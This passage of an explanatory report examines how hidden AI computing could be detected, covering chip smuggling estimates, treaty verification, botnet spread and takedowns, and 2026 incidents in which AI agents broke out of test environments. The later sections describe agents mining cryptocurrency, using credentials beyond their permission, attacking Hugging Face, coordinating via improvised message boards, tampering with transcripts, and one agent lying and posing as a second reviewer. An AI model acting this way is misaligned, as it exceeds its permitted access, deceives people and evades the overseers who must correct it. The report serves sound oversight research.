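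Epoch combined two calculations. In one, it took the known cases, discounted doubtful allegations and divided by an assumed detection rate. Its central assumption was that outsiders detect 25 percent of smuggled computing capacity, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It based this rate partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the resulting total is not evidence of how well investigators detect chip smuggling.

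The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Its median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The known cases amount to about 40 percent of that median, but the share could be anywhere from 12 percent to all of the total. This is a better indication of the detection rate, though it depends on guesses about sellers' annual volumes, which range from about 200 to 12,000 chips.

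Outsiders recognized the trade as a whole sooner than they identified its largest operations. In late 2023, about a year after the controls began, CNAS thought the volume was still fairly low. By mid-2024, The Wall Street Journal had counted more than 70 distributors and spoken to 25 of them, and The New York Times had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Reporters could find these sellers because sellers have to be visible to customers, whereas the operator of a secret data center does not need to advertise.

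None of these estimates shows where the chips went. Hao Global's 1,776 H100s would draw less than 2 megawatts, well below the size at which satellite searches have worked. All 660,000 H100-equivalents would draw around 660 megawatts, but their buyers may have spread them over hundreds of buildings.

### How much a state could hide under a treaty

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing capacity a government could keep out of an international agreement. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to locate all AI chips and move them into data centers that both sides can inspect.

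AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the scenario's deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that both governments act competently, with China hiding chips well and the United States carrying out the plan's policies. It is quoted by a reader in the discussion under the scenario.

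The low figure depends on two other assumptions, that most chips are easy to find and that companies' sales records would lead inspectors to nearly all the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say about 99 percent of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the project expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips in total. Inspectors at the few factories that make advanced chips would then keep new ones from disappearing.

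The requirement for "unambiguous" evidence also affects the figure. American agencies might suspect a hidden project long before they could prove it, as they did with Fordow. If suspicion were enough, China could hide less, but false alarms like the one over Iraq in 2003 would be more likely.

Epoch's estimates imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so even 0.1 to 1.4 percent would be 22,000 to 310,000. The AI Futures Project expects the total to be much larger by the time of a deal, and its median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That would be 1.4 percent or less of the world total only if the total were at least 107 million. It is unclear from the discussion whether the median already accounts for detection. A reply on behalf of the project says it does not, but a reader points out that the quoted estimate covers only what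 China could acquire without clear evidence reaching the United States.

Hiding 1.5 million H100-equivalents at 10,000 per site would require 150 sites, each large enough for satellites to usually detect if it isn't disguised. Sites with 1,000 each would blend in better, but this would require 1,500 sites, with many more staff and deliveries to keep secret.

The smuggling record suggests that the estimate may be too low. Epoch's median for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3 percent of the world total, more than twice the top of the AI Futures range. Much of that smuggling has since come to light, and the smugglers had three years and faced weaker enforcement than the plan assumes. But sales records are least reliable for smuggled chips. In the Supermicro case, the records would have led investigators to a front company, and they would have had to discover that it was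 a front before they could start looking for the chips.

Friedman raises a related objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that the system still requires trust because each side has to accept the other's initial declaration of how many chips it has and trust the inspectors and their equipment. He also notes that many of the verification systems do not exist yet. Public sources have so far traced only 78 percent of chips even to an owner, so reaching 98.5 percent would require governments and companies to share far more than they do now.

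The plan tolerates some hidden chips on the expectation that a small project would progress slowly. It estimates that cutting a project's research computing by a factor of ten would make a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research 6 times slower (range 3.5 to 8). If the same relationship held for larger cuts, a project with 1.5 percent of the computing would be about 26 times slower (range 10 to 44). According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's own conclusion is that a hidden project would need more than a decade.

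Better algorithms could shorten that time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan argues that researchers may publish a method efficient enough to make AI dangerous on modest hardware. Another replies that around 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing. The plan includes measures to slow such progress, but the first commenter thinks they are too weak because researchers could still share their ideas. If an efficient method became public, even the bottom of the 0.1 to 1.4 percent range might be too much to leave hidden.

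Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that taking several days to detect a violation could be too slow, and that a cheating state might use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. This danger is greatest if a government suddenly takes over the large, declared data centers on its own territory. A secret project with 1 percent of the world's chips would have far less computing power, so outsiders would probably have longer to find it.

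## Botnets built from hijacked devices

A botnet's operator doesn't need a building, a power contract or a chip supplier, because other people have already bought the machines and pay for their electricity. Botnets therefore mostly lack the heat, construction and purchases that exposed other covert projects. They still produce network traffic, and the amount depends on how the botnet spreads and what its operator does with it. Researchers recognized some botnets within a day, while the operators of others sold services for years.

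### What a botnet gives off

Some operators use worms, which make each infected device search for others to infect. Others hide malicious software in free programs, or install it on devices before they go on sale. The infected devices then contact a command server for instructions, or pass instructions among themselves in a peer-to-peer network. Operators earn money through denial-of-service attacks, which flood websites with traffic until they fail, or by renting out the devices as proxies, so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary home. Some also use the devices for fraud or to mine cryptocurrency.

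The search for new victims is the easiest of these activities to see. Researchers run "network telescopes", large blocks of internet addresses with few or no computers behind them, so most of the traffic that arrives comes from someone searching at random. If a device sends r probes a second to random addresses, the average time between hits on a telescope of n addresses is

T = 2³² / (r × n) seconds,

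because the older and still common type of internet address has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, used a telescope with 4.7 million addresses. A device sending only five probes a second would hit it about every three minutes. A botnet that spreads through free software need not send it anything.

### Conficker and Mirai

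Conficker was a worm that infected Windows computers. Until 20 November 2008, a network telescope at the University of California, San Diego, recorded at most 3,222 addresses an hour probing the part of Windows that Conficker attacked. On the afternoon of 21 November, it recorded 114,911 in one hour (Aben, 2009, *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*). The first serious public report of an outbreak came the next day.

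Specialists were already watching for such a worm. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 23 October and warned that a worm could exploit it. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US government, security experts meeting near Washington that day agreed to monitor the flaw closely.

Mirai took longer to recognize, although it was just as noisy. It infected cameras, routers and video recorders by trying common factory passwords. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that it became active on 1 August 2016 and at first doubled in size every 76 minutes. At that rate, one infected device would grow to 65,000 in about 20 hours, which matches the measurements by Antonakakis and colleagues. The first public reports appeared on 31 August.

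A lag of 30 days is short compared with those of the nuclear programs, but Mirai did much of its growing on the first day. The telescope recorded the outbreak from the beginning, and Cloudflare describes records from decoy devices in which Mirai accounted for half of the login scans by the second day. Most people heard of Mirai only in September, when it attacked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with more than 600 gigabits of traffic a second.

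### Carna, 911 S5 and Raptor Train

Four years before Mirai, an anonymous researcher used the same weakness to build Carna, a botnet for surveying the whole internet. It ran on 420,000 devices from March to December 2012, according to SecurityWeek. The public learned of it on 17 March 2013, when the researcher announced it on a mailing list and released the results in *Internet Census 2012*, claiming to have already shut it down. Carna was roughly as large as Mirai and also sent probes across the internet, but it did not attack anyone, so no victim had a reason to investigate.

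The proxy network 911 S5 lasted much longer. Its operators spread malware through free VPN programs and pirated software from 2014 to July 2022, according to the US Justice Department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*. Criminals rented the infected computers to hide their locations. The government traced 560,000 fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits to those computers, with losses of more than $5.9 billion.

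The service had a public website by 2016 and was popular on criminal forums, but its operators hid how they recruited the computers and said that every owner had agreed to the terms of use. Brian Krebs reported in KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that antivirus companies seemed to treat the program as "potentially unwanted" instead of malicious, partly because makers of such software often sue. Researchers at the University of Sherbrooke in Canada found that the most common antivirus programs could not detect it. The researchers worked out how the network recruited its machines and briefed police forces from several countries on 9 June 2022, about eight years after the network began.

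American investigators found 911 S5 separately, while looking into about 2,525 fraudulent orders placed with an online shop for military families. Criminals in Ghana and the United States had used the network to place the orders. The Justice Department didn't say in its announcement when investigators found the network, so the government may have recognized 911 S5 before the Canadian researchers did.

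Raptor Train was a quieter network of routers, cameras and storage devices that Chinese state-backed hackers used to disguise their traffic. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the American internet company Lumen, never saw it carry out a denial-of-service attack. The group found the botnet in mid-2023 and dates its formation to May 2020, a lag of about three years. WA SOC's *ASD Publishes Joint Advisory on China Linked Botnet Operations* (2024) summarizes an official advisory that puts the start in mid-2021, which would shorten the lag to two years.

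The botnet eventually became more visible as it grew. Its operators used between one and five command servers from 2020 to 2022, and about 60 by the summer of 2024. By then, so many infected devices were looking up one of its command domains that it appeared in public rankings of the million most popular domains. The operators also logged in to manage the servers almost entirely during Chinese working hours, Monday to Friday. This pattern helped Black Lotus Labs to identify them, but an AI operator would not have to follow it.

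### Why counts of addresses exceed counts of devices

Official statements often give a botnet's size as a number of internet addresses. The Justice Department linked 911 S5 to more than 19 million addresses and "millions" of computers. Fortune (2024) reported this as 19 million computers. The Canadian researchers found only about 120,000 for rent at one time, and a company that monitors proxy services counted nearly 200,000.

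The difference arises mainly because many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) note in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that German providers typically did this every 24 hours, while a Dutch subscriber could keep an address for months. Over a month, 1,000 infected computers could therefore appear as 30,000 addresses in Germany but as little more than 1,000 in the Netherlands. Antonakakis and colleagues saw 55.4 million addresses running Mirai's scans over seven months, about 92 for each of the 600,000 devices infected at its peak.

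Counting addresses over a short period largely solves this problem. Asghari and colleagues used the average number of distinct addresses per hour, which misses machines that are switched off but counts very few twice. Address counts can also be too low because many devices can share one address, which is why Asghari and colleagues excluded India from their study.

Turnover among the devices also inflates totals. Black Lotus Labs counted more than 60,000 active devices in Raptor Train at its peak in June 2023 and an average of about 30,000 in August 2024. The official count for June 2024 was 260,000, and Hive Pro's *Raptor Train Paradox* reports that the operators' database listed over 1.2 million. Turnover explains part of the difference. The average device stayed in the botnet for 17 days, so keeping 30,000 active for a year takes about 640,000 infections, many of them probably repeats.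 The official count may also cover more than a single day, or include devices that Black Lotus Labs could not see.

Comparing two incomplete counts can give an idea of how many machines both of them missed. On 25 January 2009, Aben's telescope recorded 1.27 million addresses that were probably infected with Conficker. A separate set of servers, which Conficker's victims contacted for instructions, recorded 1.51 million, and 580,722 addresses appeared in both. If the two methods were independent, the total would be

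N = (1.27 million × 1.51 million) / 0.58 million ≈ 3.3 million.

Together they recorded about 2.2 million, so a third would have escaped both. The estimate is rough because some addresses belonged to uninfected machines, and a computer that is hard to detect with one method may also be hard to detect with the other. Aben did not make this calculation but thought the number missed could be significant.

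### The largest networks of 2025 and 2026

Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices, emerged in late 2024 and was launching record-breaking attacks by mid-2025, according to *US shuts down four botnets responsible for record breaking cyberattacks* (2026). In October 2025 its operators used it to start Kimwolf, a variant for Android devices. Akamai, an internet company that helped disrupt the networks, estimated that they contained between 1 million and 4 million devices.

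CyberScoop reports that Kimwolf spread by abusing commercial proxy networks. A proxy inside someone's home can let outsiders reach other devices there that a router would normally shield. Researchers who studied 911 S5 warned of this danger in 2022.

The United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the command systems of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets on 19 March 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) puts the combined total at more than 3 million devices. It also reports that Krebs publicly named a suspected Kimwolf operator in February and that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa in May. Their attacks exposed the botnets quickly, but the authorities took at least nine months from Aisuru's first record-breaking attacks to cut off its command servers.

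Other large networks came from the companies that supplied the devices. In November 2026, security firms working with Japanese police disrupted XCPE, a network of more than 1.3 million Android devices in over 200 countries. The firms had high confidence that the manufacturer itself had built the botnet to make money, according to Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026). *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the manufacturer as Videostrong, a Chinese company. Preinstalled malware does not have to search the internet for victims, so a network telescope is little help in finding it.

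BADBOX 2.0 was larger and also included devices that were infected before sale. Google sued its unnamed operators in July 2025 and said the botnet included more than 10 million Android devices, mainly cheap TV boxes and similar products. Four months earlier, the security company HUMAN had reported about 1 million. Growth may explain some of the gap, but the companies may also have counted differently.

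Governments have also been finding more networks like Raptor Train. American authorities disrupted another in August 2026 (Ahmed 2026, *US Disrupts Global Botnet Used by China-Linked QTFY Hackers*). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the United States and its allies have warned that China-linked hackers now use such networks "strategically, and at scale".

The table gives the main dates and sizes. Recognition means that outsiders had identified the botnet, even if they did not yet know who ran it.

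| Botnet | Start | Recognition | Peak size | Takedown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 21 November 2008 | 22 November 2008 | Millions of PCs | Early 2009 (control mostly blocked) |
| Carna | March 2012 | March 2013 | 420,000 devices | Closed by its author |
| 911 S5 | 2014 | June 2022 or earlier | 120,000 to 200,000 PCs for rent at once in 2022 | Closed July 2022, seized May 2024 |
| Mirai | 1 August 2016 | 31 August 2016 | 600,000 devices | No single takedown |
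| Raptor Train | May 2020 or mid-2021 | Mid-2023 | 60,000 active devices, or 260,000 by the official count | September 2024 |
| Aisuru and Kimwolf | Late 2024 and October 2025 | Aisuru by mid-2025 | 1 million to 4 million devices | March 2026 |

### Removing a botnet after finding it

Conficker was discovered quickly, but discovery alone did little to stop it. Each day the infected computers used a formula to generate 250 website names, then tried to reach those sites for instructions. The operator needed to register only one of the names, so defenders had to block all of them. An informal group of companies and researchers did this for most of early 2009. When a new version began generating 50,000 names a day, the group enlisted internet authorities in more than 100 countries and still blocked most of the names.

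Mistakes in March 2009 let Conficker's operator update part of the botnet. In April, some of the computers began showing advertisements for fake antivirus software, which almost a million people bought. The operator largely abandoned the botnet after that. Police arrested several people connected with the fake software in 2011, but when The Rendon Group wrote its history of Conficker, nobody could say whether the malware had one author or many.

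The infections remained. Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years later. In each country, the number first grew to a peak, H, at time t_P, and then fell steadily:

infected machines at time t = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P)).

The median decay rate, γ, was 0.009 a week, or a decline of 37 percent a year. At that rate, the number of infections halves every year and a half and takes almost ten years to fall by 99 percent. Infections did not fall measurably faster in the several countries that had set up national centers to help people clean their computers. Internet providers may have seen little point in contacting customers about a botnet that no longer had an operator.

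Peer-to-peer botnets are even harder to remove because they do not rely on a central server. Mozi, which appeared in 2019, infected routers and video recorders. In late 2023 someone sent its devices an update that shut the malware down. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found about 12,500 infected hosts a day in 2025, although many people had considered the botnet finished. Earlier studies had found daily averages of 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. Devices that still carried the malware kept infecting others without anyone directing them.

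The peer-to-peer botnet Sality ran for 23 years before American and European authorities disrupted it in September 2026 (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). By then it was fairly small. Ahmed (2026), in *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years*, links it to 11 million IP addresses, while TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints* reports over 15,000 machines, about one for every 700 addresses.

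The FBI took over Raptor Train's command servers under a court order and used them to send disabling commands to the infected devices. The operators tried to stop this by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic but failed, according to the US Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. The operation came more than a year after Black Lotus Labs found the botnet, and the number of command servers had grown more than fivefold in that time.

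Cleaning the devices also leaves the people who hijacked them free to start again. The Justice Department named a publicly traded Beijing company, Integrity Technology Group, as Raptor Train's operator. In October 2026, two years after the takedown, the United States seized more hacking tools linked to the company (Woollacott, 2026, *US seizes vulnerability scanning and spear phishing tools used by China-sponsored hackers*). 911 S5 closed after a data breach in July 2022 and came back under another name (Spur, *CloudRouter*). Police arrested its alleged administrator, Yunhe Wang, in May 2024 and seized more than 70 servers.

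### Mining on hijacked servers

Intruders can also use hijacked machines for computing. Smominru, a botnet that mined the cryptocurrency Monero, had infected about 526,000 Windows machines by early 2018, many of them servers. The security company Proofpoint estimated that the botnet earned about $8,500 a day, or less than two cents per machine.

Renting out connections seems to have paid much better than mining cryptocurrency. 911 S5 brought in about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022, or roughly $60,000 a day. With 120,000 to 200,000 computers, that is 30 to 50 cents a day per computer, around 20 to 30 times what Smominru earned. The comparison is rough because cryptocurrency prices change and the number of 911 S5 computers comes from 2022 alone, but it may explain why many operators rent out a hijacked home computer's connection and make little use of its processor.

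Mining cryptocurrency slows a machine down, uses more electricity, and can raise the owner's bill on a rented cloud server. The miner must also stay in contact with a mining pool or the currency's network. These signs do not guarantee quick discovery. In March 2024, the company Oligo Security reported that attackers had spent about seven months breaking into servers that ran Ray, a program for spreading AI work over many computers, and had used some of the servers to mine cryptocurrency. Many such servers contain the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI models run on, so an intruder could have used the same access to run AI instead.

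### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security companies call the time between a break-in and its discovery "dwell time". Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported a median of 11 days for the break-ins it investigated in 2024, down from 416 days in 2011. Part of the improvement comes from ransomware, because criminals who want a ransom have to reveal themselves. The median was five days when the attackers announced themselves and 26 days when another outsider, such as the police, told the victim.

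These medians cover only break-ins that somebody discovered and asked Mandiant to investigate. Suppose 100 break-ins happen at the beginning of January. Forty are by extortionists who reveal themselves after five days. The other 60 are by spies, and victims have a 50 percent chance of finding each spy within a year. By the end of December, investigators know of 70 break-ins, and 30 spies are still inside undetected. The median dwell time is five days for the 70 known break-ins but about three months for all 100.

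The average device spent 17 days in Raptor Train, but that is not a dwell time in this sense, because the malware usually sat only in the device's temporary memory and disappeared when the device restarted, whether or not the owner had noticed anything. The operators then infected more devices.

### How much AI computing a botnet holds

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that AI models commonly use. A router or security camera might perform 10⁹, so matching one H100 would take a million of them. The speeds in the table are rough assumptions, and the actual figures could easily be several times higher or lower.

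| Hijacked machines | Number | Assumed operations per second, each | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor Train (official count) | 260,000 | 10⁹ | 0.3 |
| Mirai at its peak | 600,000 | 10⁹ | 0.6 |
| 911 S5 PCs for rent, without graphics cards | 200,000 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 40 |
| Aisuru and Kimwolf, if all were TV boxes | 4 million | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 200 |
| Servers with eight H100s each | 100 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 800 |

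Graphics cards would raise the total for PCs, perhaps severalfold. But the small devices could do less than these totals suggest, because a large AI model does not fit in any one of them. If a model needs 70 gigabytes of memory and each camera can spare 100 megabytes, the operator would have to split the model among 700 cameras. To produce each word or piece of a word, data would have to pass through all of them in turn, which would take 35 seconds at 50 milliseconds per camera. If cameras dropped out after an average of 17 days, as Raptor Train's devices did, one of the 700 would drop out about every 35 minutes. A model small enough to fit in a single TV box would avoid these problems, but it would be much less capable.

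Hijacked GPU servers are therefore a far more realistic source of AI computing. An intruder could get the computing power of 10,000 H100s from 1,250 eight-chip servers, but would need 10 billion cameras. Server owners are more likely to notice a hijacking, however, because it costs them more. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, one server costs $480 a day and all 1,250 cost $600,000 a day, while a hijacked camera costs its owner almost nothing.

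A botnet's income could buy more AI computing than its devices provide. At the same assumed price, 911 S5's average revenue of about $22 million a year would be enough to rent around 1,000 H100s continuously, with at least 25 times the estimated computing power of the PCs it had for rent. Unlike using hijacked devices, renting H100s would leave payment records and a customer account with a cloud company.

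## AI agents that used computers without permission

People built and directed all of those botnets. Since late 2025, researchers and AI companies have also reported AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) breaking into computers or using accounts nobody had given them. In nearly every case, the agents were doing a task people had set, usually in training or a security test, and ran on systems those people could shut off.

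### Mining cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, an AI agent for programming, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

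The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with its records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had used some of the GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and had once opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company, although nobody had asked it to do these things and its assigned tasks didn't require them.

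This is the closest published case to an AI gathering computing power for some other use, but the evidence is thin. In its account, the team gives no figures for how many GPUs the agent diverted, how much it mined or how long this went on before the first alert, and mentions no attempt to disguise the mining.

*RSIGym* (2026) reports a much smaller theft and documents much more clearly how it ended. Researchers had given Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a fixed budget for building AI systems. Soon after starting, it found login credentials that it was not supposed to use for this work and used them to send requests to about 14 AI models. It checked its balance before and after each request and confirmed that it was not being charged. A second AI agent, monitoring the run in real time, reported the requests to the researchers, who stopped the run after 15 successful requests worth about $0.06.

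### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software flaws, on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an unreleased research model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to its technical report on the incident, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some were probably impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code in 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

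For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and their last on 13 July, after the security team had cut off access. Hugging Face therefore took about four days to notice the agents and cut them off, or two days from when they first obtained confidential information from its servers on 11 July. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts had connected the signals of the intrusion.

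Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, correctly attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not know which model the agents used or who was running them. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had doubted that a single step would reveal an AI, but Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions to judge from. It still assumed that an attacker was behind the agents, but they came from an OpenAI test. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized this.

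OpenAI had been receiving signals for months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a stray file to a server that OpenAI provides for installing software |
| 12 May | Agents begin leaving one another messages there |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server, and around this time an internal team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
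| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have gained administrator access, and take the server offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to begin stopping the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
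| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

OpenAI took 12 days to make the connection counting from 8 July, or almost eight weeks counting from the first internet access in May. As with Dimona, OpenAI had much of the evidence, but the right people had not put it together. When staff rebuilt the server in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not see its importance.

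The two companies identified the agents by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

Removing the agents' access took longer than finding it. The rebuilt server came online on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet two days later. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the first message board was in use, so the habit could carry over after the original server was gone. On 19 July a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found and shut down one last version of the research model's family on 29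 July.

Another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Security tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each, a Claude model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a mock system and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by a company called Irregular, was connected by mistake. The models broke into the systems of three real organizations.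 By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. No one learned at the time that an AI had written the package.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, the detailed records of what a model wrote and did. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged for signs of internet access. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Many similar cases are therefore unlikely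 to remain in those records, though AI did the searching in both reviews and could have missed the same things twice.

Meta and Google had similar incidents. A Meta spokesperson said on 5 August that a configuration error by Irregular had given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a flaw in another company's security (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta promised a full account, according to Fortune (2026), but had not yet said when the break-in happened or how long it took to find.

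Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who collects reports of such incidents, Google knew about the break-ins by July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the model did no harm and stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

OpenAI has also reported that one of its models attacked a real website from an Irregular test environment. This means four AI companies had incidents involving the same contractor, and these cases provide little evidence of how often agents would get out of environments built by others. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with the Hugging Face case, in which an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach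 the internet.

### How long the agents went unnoticed

Some of the agents left traces in public. In May, OpenAI agents working on web research tasks used little-visited public wikis to exchange thousands of messages over several weeks. Four outside researchers reported this in September. Three of them then reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May, an attack OpenAI had not disclosed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites for similar activity. Willison quotes its findings, which include unauthorized edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The edits appear to have started on 12 May.

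| Activity | Start | Recognition | Delay | Who recognized it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 using other models | Not given | During the run | 15 requests | An AI monitor |
| Hugging Face attack, seen by the victim | 9 July | About 13 July | About 4 days | Hugging Face, from security alerts |
| Hugging Face attack, seen by OpenAI | 8 July | 20 July | 12 days | OpenAI, from an alert and Hugging Face's evidence |
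| Gemini's break-ins | May | By July | About 2 months | Google |
| Claude's first three disclosed incidents | April or later | 24 July | Up to nearly 4 months | Anthropic, from transcripts |
| OpenAI agents on public wikis | 11 May | September | About 4 months | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents on Wikimedia sites | 12 May | By early October | Up to nearly 5 months | Wikimedia |
| Claude's incident in January | January | August | About 7 months | Anthropic, from transcripts |

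In the cases detected quickly, a person or an AI was watching for trouble at the time. In most of the others, the evidence stayed in a log or on a public page until someone had a reason to look. Anthropic looked because of the Hugging Face attack, without which the January incident might still be unknown.

Anthropic could search for past break-ins only because it had kept the transcripts. The victims had only their own systems' ordinary records, and those Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins. If a model were running on rented or hijacked servers, its developer would have no transcripts to search. The delays in the table that depend on a developer's records are therefore a poor guide to how quickly anyone would find an AI that had left its developer's machines.

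### Whether the agents hid what they did

Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four incidents, but the models' explanations were misleading. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

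Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the three main incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior, but monitoring that reviews a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5.

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify records. According to Wijk and colleagues, at least 20 percent of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 percent of transcripts contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which an agent's stated aim was to fool people.

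OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the 7 percent figure unless the two investigations used different records. The difference matters because a false entry can mislead a human investigator even if the agent wrote it for a machine. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

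The clearest attempt to deceive people came in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute from 25 to 28 July. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unapproved actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. When another user warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who agreed with its denial.

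Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the institute's report to 4 August, a week after the tests ended. The agent had lied to strangers, but it had written its plan in reasoning that the institute could read. No model in these cases successfully hid from the people running it, though a case in which one did would be the least likely to be discovered.

### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

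People had started all of these agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, considers whether agents inside an AI company could start a rogue deployment on their own. It covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR researcher David Rein also spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model.

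METR organized its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It found that agents could do software work that takes human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. Wiblin (2026) reports in *Landmark new METR report* that, in one test, Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling effective plans for subverting the company's monitoring from ineffective ones.

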